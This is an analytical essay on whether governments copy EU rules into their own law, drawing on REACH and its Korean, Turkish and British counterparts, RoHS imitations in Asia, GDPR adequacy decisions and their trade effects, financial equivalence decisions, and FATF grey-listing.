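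The firm that sells 20 million units outside the strict market, by contrast, could lose money under a home law. Suppose it sells 8 million of those units at home and pays $30 million a year for a separate line. A home law would require it to upgrade the 8 million units for $16 million. Keeping the separate line for the other 12 million would bring the total to $46 million, while upgrading all 20 million would cost $40 million. The firm would upgrade everything and pay $10 million a year more than it does now, so it has a reason to oppose the law unless its rivals would lose even more. Here the home law causes the firm to adopt the strict version in every other market, which reverses Bradford's sequence.

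Almada (2025) makes the same objection in general terms in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, arguing that companies that might promote EU rules abroad may instead lobby against them if they find the rules cumbersome or can sell different products in different places. Exporters may also fail to persuade their own governments, because firms that sell only to local customers can be more numerous. And a company that advertises its high standards may not want the law to force its rivals to match them.

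Companies can adopt a strict standard to prevent legislation. Frankenreiter suggests this as one possible reason why the largest online services extended GDPR-style rights to Americans. They were under growing scrutiny in the United States and may have hoped to show that no new law was necessary. If this conjecture is right, companies that adopt a regulation's standards voluntarily can make other jurisdictions less likely to copy it into law.

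Bradford writes that governments often don't formally adopt the stricter rule, and she names American competition law, privacy law and food safety rules as areas where companies adapted but the law did not change. When governments do copy the rule, she argues, implementation is not a problem because companies already comply. That is true of exporters, but a domestic law exists mainly to change what other firms do, and those firms have had no reason to prepare for it.

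### REACH and the laws modelled on it

Chemical safety is a good test of both steps, because REACH affects exporters in many countries and several governments have passed laws that resemble it. REACH requires companies to register chemicals starting at one tonne a year, a rule known as "no data, no market". The registration must describe the chemical's properties and uses, with more data required at higher tonnages. Companies that register the same chemical are expected to share data and file jointly. Regulators can then evaluate the data, restrict a chemical, or place it on a list of substances that companies may use only with permission. Biedenkopf writes in *EU and South Korean Chemicals Policy* that governments have historically tended to regulate chemicals only after accidents, and that collecting data in advance is meant to let them act sooner.

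A manufacturer outside the EU cannot register a chemical itself, but it can appoint an "only representative", a person or company based in the EU that registers on its behalf. Its EU customers then do not have to register as importers. The manufacturer's access to the market therefore depends on its own data and representative, whatever its government's chemicals law requires.

Firms can spread only part of such a law by themselves. A cosmetics company can remove a suspect ingredient from its products worldwide. Bradford reports that Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to be compatible with REACH, and that Dow Chemical announced that all its production would be consistent with it. These examples fit her theory, but they are a few well-known companies, not a survey. The duty to register can spread only if governments copy it, because a company has nowhere to file a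 registration in a country without a register.

South Korea copied much of REACH in its Act on the Registration and Evaluation of Chemicals (K-REACH), which passed in 2013 and took effect in 2015. According to Sasso's *Public pressure gets the job done*, an article for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, K-REACH also had "no data, no market", joint registration and "only representatives". It differed from REACH by requiring companies to register every new chemical but only a priority list of about 2,000 existing ones, and to report each year how much they produced or imported. The law firm Alston & Bird (2013) noted that Korea had also added safety reviews, labels, sales bans and recalls for consumer products, none of which were in REACH.

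Korea's reasons were partly domestic. A chemical used in household humidifiers had killed 18 people by the count at the time, and an accident at a chemical plant the following year injured thousands. Sasso reports that legislators had dropped many of the bill's health protections under pressure from industry and put them back when the public demanded tighter control. This fits poorly with the lobbying theory, under which at least the exporting part of industry should ask for the law. But the accidents cannot explain everything, because the environment ministry had published its draft in February 2011, before the humidifier deaths became a national scandal, and Biedenkopf (2013), in *Assessing Possibilities for Enhanced EU-South Korea Cooperation on Chemical Regulation*, counts five amendments to the previous chemicals law between 2004 and 2008. REACH probably supplied the structure of a reform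 the government already wanted, and the accidents probably determined how strict it would be.

Korean officials said the similarity to REACH would reduce the burden on companies, because a firm that had registered in Europe would know the procedure and could reuse its data. Reuse depends on who owns the data, because companies often generate it jointly and a member of a European consortium may need the others' agreement before using it in Korea. An industry consultant told European Coatings, in *Trend towards tighter chemical regulations in Korea*, that registrants were getting their data mainly through the European consortia.

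Korea has since moved closer to the EU by tightening some rules and relaxing others. It extended registration to existing chemicals in general, with deadlines that depend on tonnage and hazard, as in the EU. In January 2025, it also raised the limit for simpler notification of new chemicals from 0.1 tonnes to one tonne a year, according to the consultancy CIRS Group's *South Korea Updates K-REACH Regulations, Easing Notification Requirements for New Chemical Substances*. One tonne is also the EU's threshold. BSEF, the bromine industry's association, wrote in *South Korean National Assembly amends laws regarding chemical control and safety* that the changes were meant to meet global standards and increase competitiveness. Here industry interests did favour alignment with Europe, but alignment meant a lighter rule.

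**Turkey** followed the EU text more closely. Its 2017 regulation, KKDIK, has a name that means registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. It uses the one-tonne threshold and lets foreign manufacturers appoint "only representatives". Turkey is a candidate for EU membership and has a customs union with the EU, so it had agreed to align its product rules with the EU's whether or not its exporters lobbied for that. It has since postponed the registration deadlines, originally set for the end of 2023.

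**Britain** has the closest copy, because it converted REACH into domestic law when it left the EU. It did so to avoid a gap in the law, so this is more a case of continuity than of one government persuading another. Britain had almost the same text as the EU, the same history of enforcement and companies that had already registered, yet from January 2021 the EU no longer accepted registrations held by companies in Great Britain. A British manufacturer now needs an importer or an only representative in the EU, just as it would if Britain had no chemicals law. Companies also have to register again in Britain, and the government has repeatedly postponed the deadlines for submitting full data, much of which belongs to European consortia.

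**China and Taiwan** borrowed more selectively. China's 2010 rules, which consultants nicknamed "China REACH", require data on new chemicals but not on the tens of thousands already on its national inventory. Taiwan, which began registration in 2014, also covers existing chemicals but has asked for full data on only a short list of them. Both avoided the most expensive part of REACH, gathering data on substances that companies have sold for decades. Contact between officials may have mattered in China. A Chinese environment ministry centre and the German Environment Agency produced the *Sino-German Chemicals Management Joint Research Project Report* (Li, Klauk and colleagues, 2020).

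The United States is the clearest negative case. It has large chemical exporters, including Dow, and campaigners there held REACH up as a model. Heyen (2012), in *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate*, notes that even before REACH entered into force, the European Commission wanted it to become a global standard, and that several authors thought it could have far-reaching influence through the California effect. Yet when Congress reformed the main US chemicals law in 2016, it left most of the work of assessing existing chemicals to the regulator and did not adopt a general duty to register them with safety data.

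Cha and Koo (2020), in *Who Embraces Technical Barriers to Trade?*, used a regression across many countries to study how closely each had aligned its rules with REACH, measured in ranked levels. Competition for export markets and communication across borders both predicted closer alignment, while ties through intergovernmental institutions did not. The result on competition supports the view that trade with Europe matters, but it does not show whether exporters lobbied for the law or governments acted on their own to protect exports. The Korean case suggests that this difference is important.

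### Simpler limits on substances in electronics

The EU's RoHS Directive, in force since July 2006, is a much simpler market access condition. As first adopted, it limited lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two groups of flame retardants in electrical and electronic equipment. The limit is 0.1% of the weight of each material in a product, or 0.01% for cadmium. A government that wants to copy this needs the list, the limits and some way to test products, but not an agency that can evaluate thousands of scientific files.

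*The Policy Impact of Product-Related Environmental Regulations in Asia* (Michida, 2014) lists nine jurisdictions outside the EU with similar regulations or standards. Many kept the idea of limiting these substances but changed which products the rule covers or what happens to a product that exceeds the limits.

| Jurisdiction | Start | Main difference from the EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 2006 | Products above the limits may be sold with an orange label |
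| California | January 2007 | Covers fewer products |
| China | March 2007 | Began with labelling; covers different products |
| Thailand | February 2009 | Voluntary standard |
| India | 2014 for the limits on substances | Part of wider rules on electronic waste |

California's statute relies on the EU directive to an unusual degree. It bars the sale of the devices it covers if the directive would bar them because of the heavy metals they contain, so the state did not have to set its own limits.

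Thailand offers the best support for the claim that exporters ask for foreign rules at home. Michida reports that industry demand drove the Thai standard, though the companies' motives differed somewhat from those in Bradford's account. They wanted a common specification to replace their customers' many different ones, a larger local supply of compliant parts, and facilities to verify compliance. A television contains parts from many suppliers, and one non-compliant part can keep the whole set out of Europe. An exporter in this position wants a home standard because it needs other local firms to comply, whether or not they compete with it. This motive should be strongest for rules that apply to every component of a product, and weak for rules that each firm can meet on its own.

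Asian governments also had two defensive reasons for introducing such rules, according to IDE-JETRO's *Impact of Product-related Environmental Regulations (PRERs) on Policies in Asia*: to prepare exporters by imposing similar requirements at home, and to keep out products that fail to meet the standard. Once a large market bans a product, its makers may try to sell it in countries that have not.

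Biedenkopf (2012), in *Hazardous Substances in Electronics*, argues that the EU rule triggered and shaped the Chinese one. Chinese policymakers wanted to keep their industry competitive, but they were also responding to pollution from electronic waste and, in part, to the symbolic appeal of following the EU. Biedenkopf attributes the differences between the two rules largely to the limited capacity of China's economy, administration and legal system to adopt the European version. The rules grew more alike as Chinese officials learned from the EU's experience. This fits the "experimentalist" view of regulation, in which regulators watch one another's results and copy selectively. Ben Crum (2025) contrasts this view with the Brussels Effect in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*.

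Widespread compliance by firms did not always lead to a law. In a 2012 survey of 370 manufacturers in Penang, Malaysia, which Michida summarises, 61% had taken steps to comply with rules on chemicals in products, including 56% of locally owned firms. Malaysia does not appear on her list of places with RoHS-like rules. Governments could help exporters without passing a law. Singapore published guides for small firms and a list of compliant suppliers, and Thailand set up a committee of manufacturers, officials and researchers in 2001, while the EU was still drafting the directive.

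Governments copied RoHS sooner than they copied REACH's registration system. Most of the RoHS versions on Michida's list began within three years of the EU's. K-REACH took effect more than eight years after the EU adopted REACH, and KKDIK more than ten. This is plausibly because RoHS is simpler, but there are other differences. East Asia makes much of the world's electronics, so its governments had an unusually large stake in RoHS. REACH was also more contentious. By June 2011, 34 members of the World Trade Organization had raised concerns about it, compared with 13 for RoHS.

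RoHS was easy for governments to alter, and this flexibility created problems for the exporters it was supposed to help. Parts cross several Asian borders before a finished product leaves for Europe, and each country's version may cover different goods or require a different label. Michida warns that these differences could themselves become a trade barrier, especially for small suppliers that cannot keep track of them all.

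## Adequacy decisions in data protection

GDPR restricts the export of personal data, because a company could otherwise escape the law by moving its European customers' records to a country without such a law. Unless an exception applies, data may leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) only if the destination's law protects it well enough or the exporter arranges protection some other way. An adequacy decision finds that a whole country's law protects data well enough, so companies can send data there without special contracts or a regulator's permission. Only a government can earn this status for its companies, so adequacy is a good test of whether governments copy a law to meet its conditions for recognition.

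### How a country obtains a decision

Article 45 of the GDPR lists the factors the European Commission must assess, and *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) sorts them into three groups. The first is the country's legal system as a whole, including respect for human rights, public authorities' access to personal data and people's means of redress. The second is whether the country has an independent data protection authority that works in practice. The third is the country's international commitments, such as membership of the Council of Europe's data protection convention.

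To get an adequacy decision, a country must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which is a stricter test than the word "adequate" suggests. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, explains that before 1995 many European countries allowed data exports only to places with equivalent protection. The Data Protection Directive of 1995, GDPR's predecessor, kept that standard among member states and, as a compromise, required only "adequate" protection in other countries. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice removed most of the difference by ruling that "adequate" meant "essentially equivalent". The Commission assesses the effect of a country's rules, not their wording, so a country can pass with a law that shares little text with GDPR.

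The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page sets out the procedure. The Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (the EU's national regulators acting together) gives a non-binding opinion, representatives of the member states vote, and the Commission adopts the decision. This formal stage can be quick. Brazil's took less than five months, from September 2025 to January 2026, even though the Board's opinion ran to 145 pages.

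By September 2026, sixteen countries and territories and one international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, had adequacy decisions. Some decisions cover only part of a country. Canada's applies to commercial organisations under its private-sector privacy law, and the American decision applies to companies that have joined a special scheme.

The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can amend, suspend or repeal it. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy 2025* reports that in January 2024 the Commission finished reviewing the eleven decisions it had made under the 1995 directive and kept them all. Some governments had acted before the review ended. Switzerland, for example, brought a revised data protection act into force in September 2023, partly to keep its decision. In June 2025 the Commission extended Britain's decision only briefly while it assessed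 changes to British data law, then renewed it that December. Adequacy therefore gives governments that already have it a reason to stay close to EU law, although no country has yet lost its decision through a review.

### The two decisions that the court annulled

The Court of Justice has annulled only two adequacy decisions, both for the United States. Under the first, the Safe Harbor scheme of 2000, American companies could receive European data if they promised to follow seven privacy principles. More than 4,500 companies used it. After Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, complained about Facebook, the court ruled in 2015 that Safe Harbor did not sufficiently limit American authorities' access to Europeans' data (Schrems I). The Commission and the US government agreed a more detailed scheme, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court annulled it in 2020 because it found American surveillance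 powers disproportionate and Europeans' means of redress insufficient (Schrems II).

The US government responded in 2022 with an executive order that limited electronic surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. The Commission adopted a third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, in 2023.

The court makes the recognition condition more credible, because the Commission risks annulment if it approves an important trading partner with inadequate protection. *EU adequacy assessments* (2025), an article in the Common Market Law Review, concludes that the Commission historically took trade into account and approved countries whose protection fell short. The article finds that the criteria are now stricter but still applied inconsistently. The court can correct a lenient decision only if somebody brings a case, and so far it has struck down only decisions on the United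 States. The threat of annulment also makes adequacy less valuable to companies. After Schrems I, companies that relied on Safe Harbor had four months to find another legal basis for their transfers.

### Contracts that firms can sign themselves

When no adequacy decision covers a transfer, most companies use standard contractual clauses. These are templates written by the Commission, in which the foreign recipient promises the European exporter that it will protect the data. Multinational groups can instead adopt binding corporate rules for transfers between their own companies, if a European regulator approves them. *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII* (Saluste, 2025) contrasts contractual safeguards, which cover only the companies that adopt them, with an adequacy decision, which can cover every company in a country.

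These contracts reduce the pressure on governments, because a company in a country without an adequacy decision can pay for its own access to European data, as a chemicals exporter does under REACH.

The contracts are expensive, though. Companies may have to map their data flows, hire specialists and pay for outside audits, and they must redraft the clauses when their use of the data changes. Because much of this cost is fixed, it burdens small firms most. Large companies can afford the contracts, so they may not lobby for an adequacy decision, even though they are probably the companies legislators listen to most.

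A contract cannot bind an intelligence agency, so the foreign government's law still matters to some extent. An exporter that uses the clauses must assess whether the destination's law lets the recipient keep its promises, and may have to add technical protection such as encryption. Sweeping surveillance powers therefore also make contracts harder to use. Europe may be moving towards making contracts easier to use. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) supported the use of other bodies' model clauses when a recipient passes data on to a further country.

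### What a decision is worth in trade

Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026), in *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club*, estimated how much an adequacy decision increases trade. Companies in countries without one could already use contracts to transfer data, so the estimate roughly measures what a government can gain from adequacy beyond what contracts already provide.

They used a gravity model, which economists use to explain trade between two countries by their size, distance and other ties. The details are in a 2025 draft of the same paper, where Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues analysed trade from 1995 to 2020. Their main definition of digital trade covers telecommunications, information technology services, publishing and broadcasting, and computer and electronic equipment. The model compares digital with non-digital exports between the same two countries. In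 simplified form it is

log(expected exports) = baselines + b × (adequacy × digital)

The last bracket equals 1 for digital exports between an EU member and a country with adequacy, and 0 otherwise. One baseline covers everything that affects all trade between the two countries in a given year, such as a general trade agreement or warmer political relations. Others account for how much the two countries usually trade in each industry, and for each country's total exports and imports in that industry and year. With these baselines included, the coefficient b measures the extra growth of digital trade after a decision. For countries other than the United States, b is 0.083 in the fullest version, an increase of e^0.083 − 1, or about 8.7%.

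The published paper puts the increase at 7–9% relative to non-digital trade. It also finds a "club effect", in which digital trade grows between countries that both have adequacy, perhaps because their companies can more easily pass European data to one another. The effect appears only when one of the two countries is the United States, so New Zealand and Israel, for example, would gain little in trade with each other.

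The result for ordinary adequacy decisions comes from only six countries: Switzerland, Canada, Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and Japan. The trade data leave out Uruguay and five small territories, and Japan had held its decision for less than two years when the data ended. The draft also reports a simpler comparison of total digital trade, without non-digital trade as a benchmark. In that comparison, the American schemes still had a clear effect, but the estimate for other countries was close to zero.

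Ferracane and colleagues compared three countries with adequacy decisions to weighted averages of similar countries without them. Israel's total digital trade grew substantially after its decision and New Zealand's grew slightly. Argentina's did not grow, although it traded more with adequate countries other than the United States. A separate paper, *International regulatory cooperation and services trade* (2025), finds that adequacy raised exports of digitally deliverable services to other adequate countries by about 28% for Argentina and 11% for Uruguay, with effects that can take five years or more to develop. The two papers measure different kinds of trade, but the spread of results is a reason not to rely heavily on any one figure.

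Even an 8% rise may not persuade a government. For a country that exports $5 billion a year of digital goods and services to the EU, it would add $400 million to total exports if other exports stayed the same. National income would rise by less, because the people and equipment behind the extra exports would otherwise have produced something else. If a quarter of the $400 million is a real gain, adequacy is worth $100 million a year.

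Suppose the required law costs each of 100,000 domestic companies $500 a year, or $50 million in total. A government certain of getting an adequacy decision would come out $50 million ahead. If it thought its chance was one in five, it would expect a gain of only $20 million for the same $50 million cost, and would need some other reason to pass the law, such as protecting its citizens' privacy.

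### Does the prospect of adequacy drive copying?

Few countries with data privacy laws have obtained an adequacy decision. Greenleaf's count of 172 countries with such laws in March 2025 includes the 30 EU and EEA states, which need no decision. Of the other 142, at most 16, or about 11%, have one. Since GDPR took effect in 2018, the Commission has added only four countries to its list: Japan, Britain, South Korea and Brazil. By comparison, an average of more than four countries a year have passed their first privacy law since 2020.

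Governments may still legislate in the hope of an adequacy decision, even when their chances are low. This would explain why so many countries have data protection laws and so few have adequacy, and some cases fit. According to the paper on Argentina and Uruguay, both governments reformed their law to obtain a decision, and both saw that it could help trade. They also valued data protection as a right, so adequacy was not their only motive. Brazil passed its general data protection law in 2018, more than seven years before its decision. Kenya passed one in 2019, and in November 2026 Kenya and the EU announced progress towards recognising each other, which the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (2026) describes as the first such partnership between the EU and an African country. The timing in Brazil and Kenya fits hope of adequacy, but it fits other motives just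 as well.

The Commission also chooses which governments to negotiate with. Its 2017 policy paper, quoted by Ferracane and colleagues, lists "the overall political relationship" with a country among the criteria. A government with an excellent law is therefore not guaranteed an adequacy decision. Countries with adequacy decisions do have laws like the EU's, but this resemblance cannot show that adequacy caused the copying, because the Commission would not have approved most of them without it.

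Israel passed its data protection law in 1981, Switzerland in 1992 and New Zealand in 1993, all before the EU adopted its adequacy test in 1995, so adequacy can only have influenced what these countries did later. New Zealand, for instance, amended its act in 2010 to control the onward transfer of data received from abroad, and obtained its adequacy decision two years later.

Changes to regulators are stronger evidence, because an independent regulator is a specific criterion in Article 45. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that Argentina restructured its data protection authority after critics said it lacked independence. Uruguay set up an independent authority in 2009 and Japan in 2016, each three years before its adequacy decision. Colombia, whose authority is under the trade ministry, has no decision. A government that only wanted to look modern could have passed a privacy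 law without giving up control of the regulator.

The prospect of an adequacy decision thus explains certain legal revisions and institutions well, mostly in countries that had a realistic chance of getting one. It explains much less well why over a hundred other countries have privacy laws at all.

### Japan, Singapore and the United States

In *The EU's Digital Footprint*, Zhang (2025) compared Japan with Singapore because both are rich Asian countries with established data rules and strong ties to the EU. Zhang listed elements that European law had introduced or developed, including an independent regulator and extra safeguards for sensitive data, and checked how far each country had adopted them since the 1990s. European influence was weak in Singapore but grew steadily stronger in Japan.

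Japan obtained an adequacy decision in January 2019 without rewriting its whole law. In 2018 its regulator issued supplementary rules that apply only to data from the EU. These rules treat information about sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive. They also give people rights over records that a company plans to delete within six months, which Japanese law then exempted. At first, Europeans whose data was in Japan had rights that Japanese customers of the same company lacked. Japan amended its general law in 2020 to end the six-month exemption for everybody.

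The EU's adequacy decision for Japan relies partly on Japanese guarantees against certain onward transfers of European data, according to Vink (2023) in *EU Data Adequacy and Digital Trade*. These guarantees are a weak point because Japan has also promised in trade agreements with other countries to let data flow freely, and Vink argues that those promises would probably take precedence over the guarantees.

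Singapore passed its Personal Data Protection Act in 2012 and has no adequacy decision. The act does not apply to government agencies, and the regulator is part of a public body that also promotes the technology industry. To qualify, Singapore would probably have to change how the state handles data, a much larger concession than adopting special rules for companies that receive European records. It has still borrowed from Europe where that suited it, as in 2020, when it introduced a duty to report serious data breaches to the regulator within three days, close to GDPR's 72 hours.

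Zhang attributes the Japanese changes mainly to "socialisation", meaning sustained contact with EU officials and institutions, and the Singaporean ones to competition for business. This may understate how much Japan wanted an adequacy decision. Zhang treats bilateral dialogues as a sign of socialisation, but adequacy talks are bilateral dialogues that bring a commercial reward if they succeed. Japan's officials could have acted because they found European ideas persuasive, because they wanted easier data flows, or both.

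The United States has adequacy without a general federal privacy law. Under the Data Privacy Framework, a company certifies each year to the Department of Commerce that it follows a set of principles, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that break their promises. The US government changed its rules on surveillance and redress, which the EU Court of Justice had found inadequate, but it copied little else. Because companies could sign up individually, they had no need to ask Congress for a law like the GDPR.

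### Bargaining and unilateral power

Schwartz uses the Japanese and American cases to show that the EU has negotiated with other governments and accepted different ways of meeting its adequacy test. This challenges a common account of European influence. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in 2006 that the EU in effect makes privacy law for the world because it has a huge market and an unusual concern for privacy, and Bradford's account of the Brussels Effect is similar.

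Schwartz argues that the power to block data exports still gives the EU leverage. Schwartz and Bradford differ partly on who responds to it, since Bradford is mainly concerned with companies and Schwartz with governments. Schwartz also attributes the EU's influence to the appeal of European ideas about privacy and to a form of law that other countries find easy to adopt. Market power alone would not explain why Japan could confine some concessions to European data, or why the United States obtained three successive schemes without a general privacy law.

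The EU may be more flexible about adequacy than outsiders know. Commission officials told Saluste in interviews that they could combine contractual clauses with a country's own law to reach an adequacy decision, and that this option was open to countries other than the United States. GDPR does not explicitly mention the option, and Saluste found that it had come up only in talks with the few countries negotiating for adequacy. Governments that have never had such talks may therefore overestimate how much of GDPR they must copy.

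When the EU accepts special arrangements, more countries can qualify but each has to change less, which is a drawback if the aim is to spread a rule. A stricter test would make every successful applicant copy more, though some governments would presumably give up and leave their companies to use contracts instead.

Adequacy decisions are increasingly mutual. Japan and the EU recognised each other's data protection rules in 2019. *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that the EU and Brazil did the same on 26 and 27 January 2026, after the European Data Protection Board had found Brazil's rules closely aligned with the GDPR. Brazil could reciprocate because its own law contains a power much like the one in Article 45 of the GDPR.

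### How the adequacy clause itself spreads

Many other countries have also copied the clause. IAPP surveyed laws that let a regulator or minister decide which foreign countries protect data adequately, and found that several follow GDPR's model. The criteria in Albania, Armenia, Qatar, Switzerland and Dubai's financial centre generally include strong legal safeguards, an independent regulator, redress and respect for human rights. Governments are still issuing lists of countries they consider adequate. Monaco issued one by ministerial order in September 2026, *Arrêté Ministériel n° 2026-548* (2026).

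Each country that copies the clause could strengthen the incentive for others to adopt European-style law, because a country that meets the shared criteria might gain easier data flows with Japan, Brazil and Colombia as well as with the EU. Some governments adopt the EU's conclusions, so an EU decision can also ease transfers from their countries. Albania and Montenegro allow transfers to any country with an EU decision, and Colombia extends its own recognition to such countries. Uruguay's regulator recognised South Korea and American companies in the Data Privacy Framework after the EU had done so, according to a separate IAPP report. Switzerland, by contrast, makes its own assessments, and IAPP found that the Swiss list omitted Japan and South Korea.

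Countries that copy the clause may not apply it strictly. Bahrain has approved 83 countries, Botswana 45 and Colombia 43, while Japan has approved only the EU and Britain. Few governments publish their assessments, so outsiders cannot easily tell how carefully officials made them. In Nigeria, a non-profit sued in 2022 because the regulator's list included countries without data protection laws or independent authorities. A federal court struck down parts of the list in November 2023. By then Nigeria had passed a new data protection act that carried the list over, and in April 2025 IAPP reported that the new regulator had still not corrected it.

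A government that readily lists other countries as adequate loses little in the short run, but it gives those countries no reason to improve their laws. Governments can also trade recognition for something unrelated to privacy. Argentina, which had reformed its own law to win the EU's approval, has since pledged in a trade deal to recognise the United States as adequate, according to the CADE Project. Until then, Argentine companies had needed contracts or other legal mechanisms to send personal data to the United States.

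## Equivalence, blacklists and trade agreements

The EU encourages governments to copy its data protection law by offering their companies easier data transfers. In finance, tax and intellectual property, large jurisdictions have applied heavier pressure. They have withdrawn access that foreign firms already had, published the names of countries with weak laws, taxed foreign banks and made trade deals conditional on new legislation. These measures penalize countries that fail to legislate. Governments face less pressure if their firms can avoid the consequences without a new law, as many companies do by using standard contractual clauses to transfer data.

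### Equivalence decisions in finance

In an equivalence decision, the European Commission finds that a country's rules for one branch of finance achieve the same results as the EU's. Firms from that country then get easier access to EU customers. Each EU financial law has its own test, so a country can pass for one kind of firm and fail for another.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Banks, insurers and investment funds in the EU use their ratings for certain regulatory purposes. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a rating from outside the EU counts for these purposes only if an agency established in the EU endorses it or the foreign agency itself holds a European certificate. A foreign agency can get this certificate only if the European Commission has found its home country's rules equivalent. The Commission takes advice from the European Securities and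 Markets Authority (ESMA) and consults a committee of member states.

Between 2010 and 2014 the Commission recognised nine countries and territories, including Canada. Canadian regulators proposed their first rule for rating agencies in July 2010 and brought it into force in April 2012. The EU declared it equivalent that October (Ontario Securities Commission, 2013). The EU's law dates from 2009, so the timing suggests European influence, but the financial crisis had also pushed many governments to regulate rating agencies at about the same time, and an international code of conduct gave them a common source.

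We learn more from Canada's response when the EU raised its standard. The EU tightened its law in 2013 and applied the new requirements to foreign countries from June 2018. In July 2017, Canadian regulators published draft amendments to match. That November, ESMA announced that a foreign country's rules would have to meet a lower standard for endorsement than for certification. All the rating agencies then operating in Canada relied on endorsement. In the Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Notice of Amendments Relating to Designated Rating Organizations* (2018), the regulators wrote that there was therefore "no urgency" and postponed the amendments. They apparently never adopted them, since the Alberta Securities Commission's *25-101 Designated Rating Organizations* page lists no change to the rule after May 2015.

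In July 2019 the European Commission repealed its equivalence decisions for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. These were the first it had ever repealed, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries* (2019). *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1276* (2019) explains why Australia failed. Australia still met every condition it had met in 2012, and the Commission accepted that it protected confidential information well enough in its own way. But Australian law did not stop a rating agency from rating a company that owned more than 10% of the agency, did not require agencies to consult the market before making a major change to their methods, and did not require fees to reflect costs.

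Losing recognition had very little effect on these countries. A&O Shearman names only four foreign agencies that held certificates in 2017, two from the United States and one each from Japan and Mexico, and all three countries kept their equivalence. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore* (2019) reports that Singapore's regulator said the repeal would not affect its agencies because they already used endorsement. Endorsement reduced the amount of EU law that a foreign government had to copy, but it did not remove the need to meet European standards altogether. The Canadian regulators, for example, had asked ESMA to confirm that their existing rule was good enough for endorsement.

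Much more was at stake in the equivalence decision for clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a derivatives trade and pays if one of them defaults. To cover that risk, it collects deposits, called margin, from its members. Without an equivalence decision, American clearing houses could not get the recognition they needed to keep serving EU firms, and European banks that used them would have faced higher costs. An EU rule requiring firms to clear certain interest rate contracts was due to take effect in June 2016.

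The EU and the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reached a deal in February 2016 after more than three years of talks. The terms appear in the CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016). American clearing houses that wanted recognition had to show that their own internal rules met three conditions:

- On certain positions, they had to collect enough margin to cover the two days it might take to close them.
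- Their margin models had to limit sudden increases in a crisis.
- They had to hold enough resources to survive the default of two large members.

Contracts on American farm commodities that were traded and cleared within the United States were exempt.

The clearing houses could meet the conditions by changing their own rulebooks, so the United States did not have to rewrite its regulations. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on European Union Determination*, Giancarlo (2016), then a CFTC commissioner, welcomed the deal because it avoided "unacceptable changes to four decades of U.S. clearinghouse margin policy", but complained that both sides had compared their rules line by line instead of comparing results. The EU made concessions too. ESMA was already consulting on whether to let European clearing houses use a margin standard similar to the American one. In return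 for the equivalence decision, CFTC staff would propose letting European clearing houses meet many American requirements by following EU rules. Each side could restrict the other's firms, which probably explains why neither copied much from the other.

### FATF's evaluations and grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no market to close, yet many more governments have changed their laws in response to its lists. Assessors visit each country and grade it, and a country with too many failing grades automatically becomes a candidate for listing. In the early 2010s, the threshold was ten failing grades on the sixteen most important recommendations. The country then has some time to improve. If FATF's members decide that it has made too little progress, they add it to a public list of countries under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list, and publish the reforms it must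 make. To get off the list, the country has to complete the reforms and host another visit from assessors. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that FATF had listed by 2025.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. FATF also has a blacklist, but it has asked its members to take countermeasures against only Iran and North Korea. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that private banks impose the penalty. Regulators can fine banks heavily for failing to screen risky customers, but nobody has told the banks exactly how to measure a country's risk. The grey list gives them a simple, credible signal that they can put into their risk models. They then check payments to and from the listed country more closely, charge more for them or stop doing business there. Banks in the listed country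 lose money and press their government to pass the law.

In a 2023 talk on *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the book that grew out of this research, Morse said that about twenty countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, the year before FATF introduced its current lists. Six years later, more than a hundred did. None of the countries FATF later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. After 60 months, almost every listed country had a strong law, while an unlisted country had about a 25% chance of having one. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took longer to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

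Morse also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. This may look inconsistent with the other figures, since 100% is only four times 25%. The two fit together if "eight times" refers to the hazard, the chance of adopting in any one month. If 75% of unlisted countries still lack the law after five years, and listed countries face eight times the hazard throughout, the share of listed countries with the law is

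1 − 0.75^8 ≈ 0.90

or about 90%.

FATF lists the countries with the worst laws. These have the most room to improve, and some also receive drafting help from international organisations, so comparing them with unlisted countries may overstate the effect of listing. But unlisted countries may pass laws to stay off the list, which would make the measured effect too small. The size of the gap and the reversal after 2010 make it hard to believe that listing had no effect. Morse's case studies also support her explanation. In the Philippines, which depends on money sent home by workers abroad, the remittance industry lobbied for reform. Countries that relied most on cross-border banking complied fastest.

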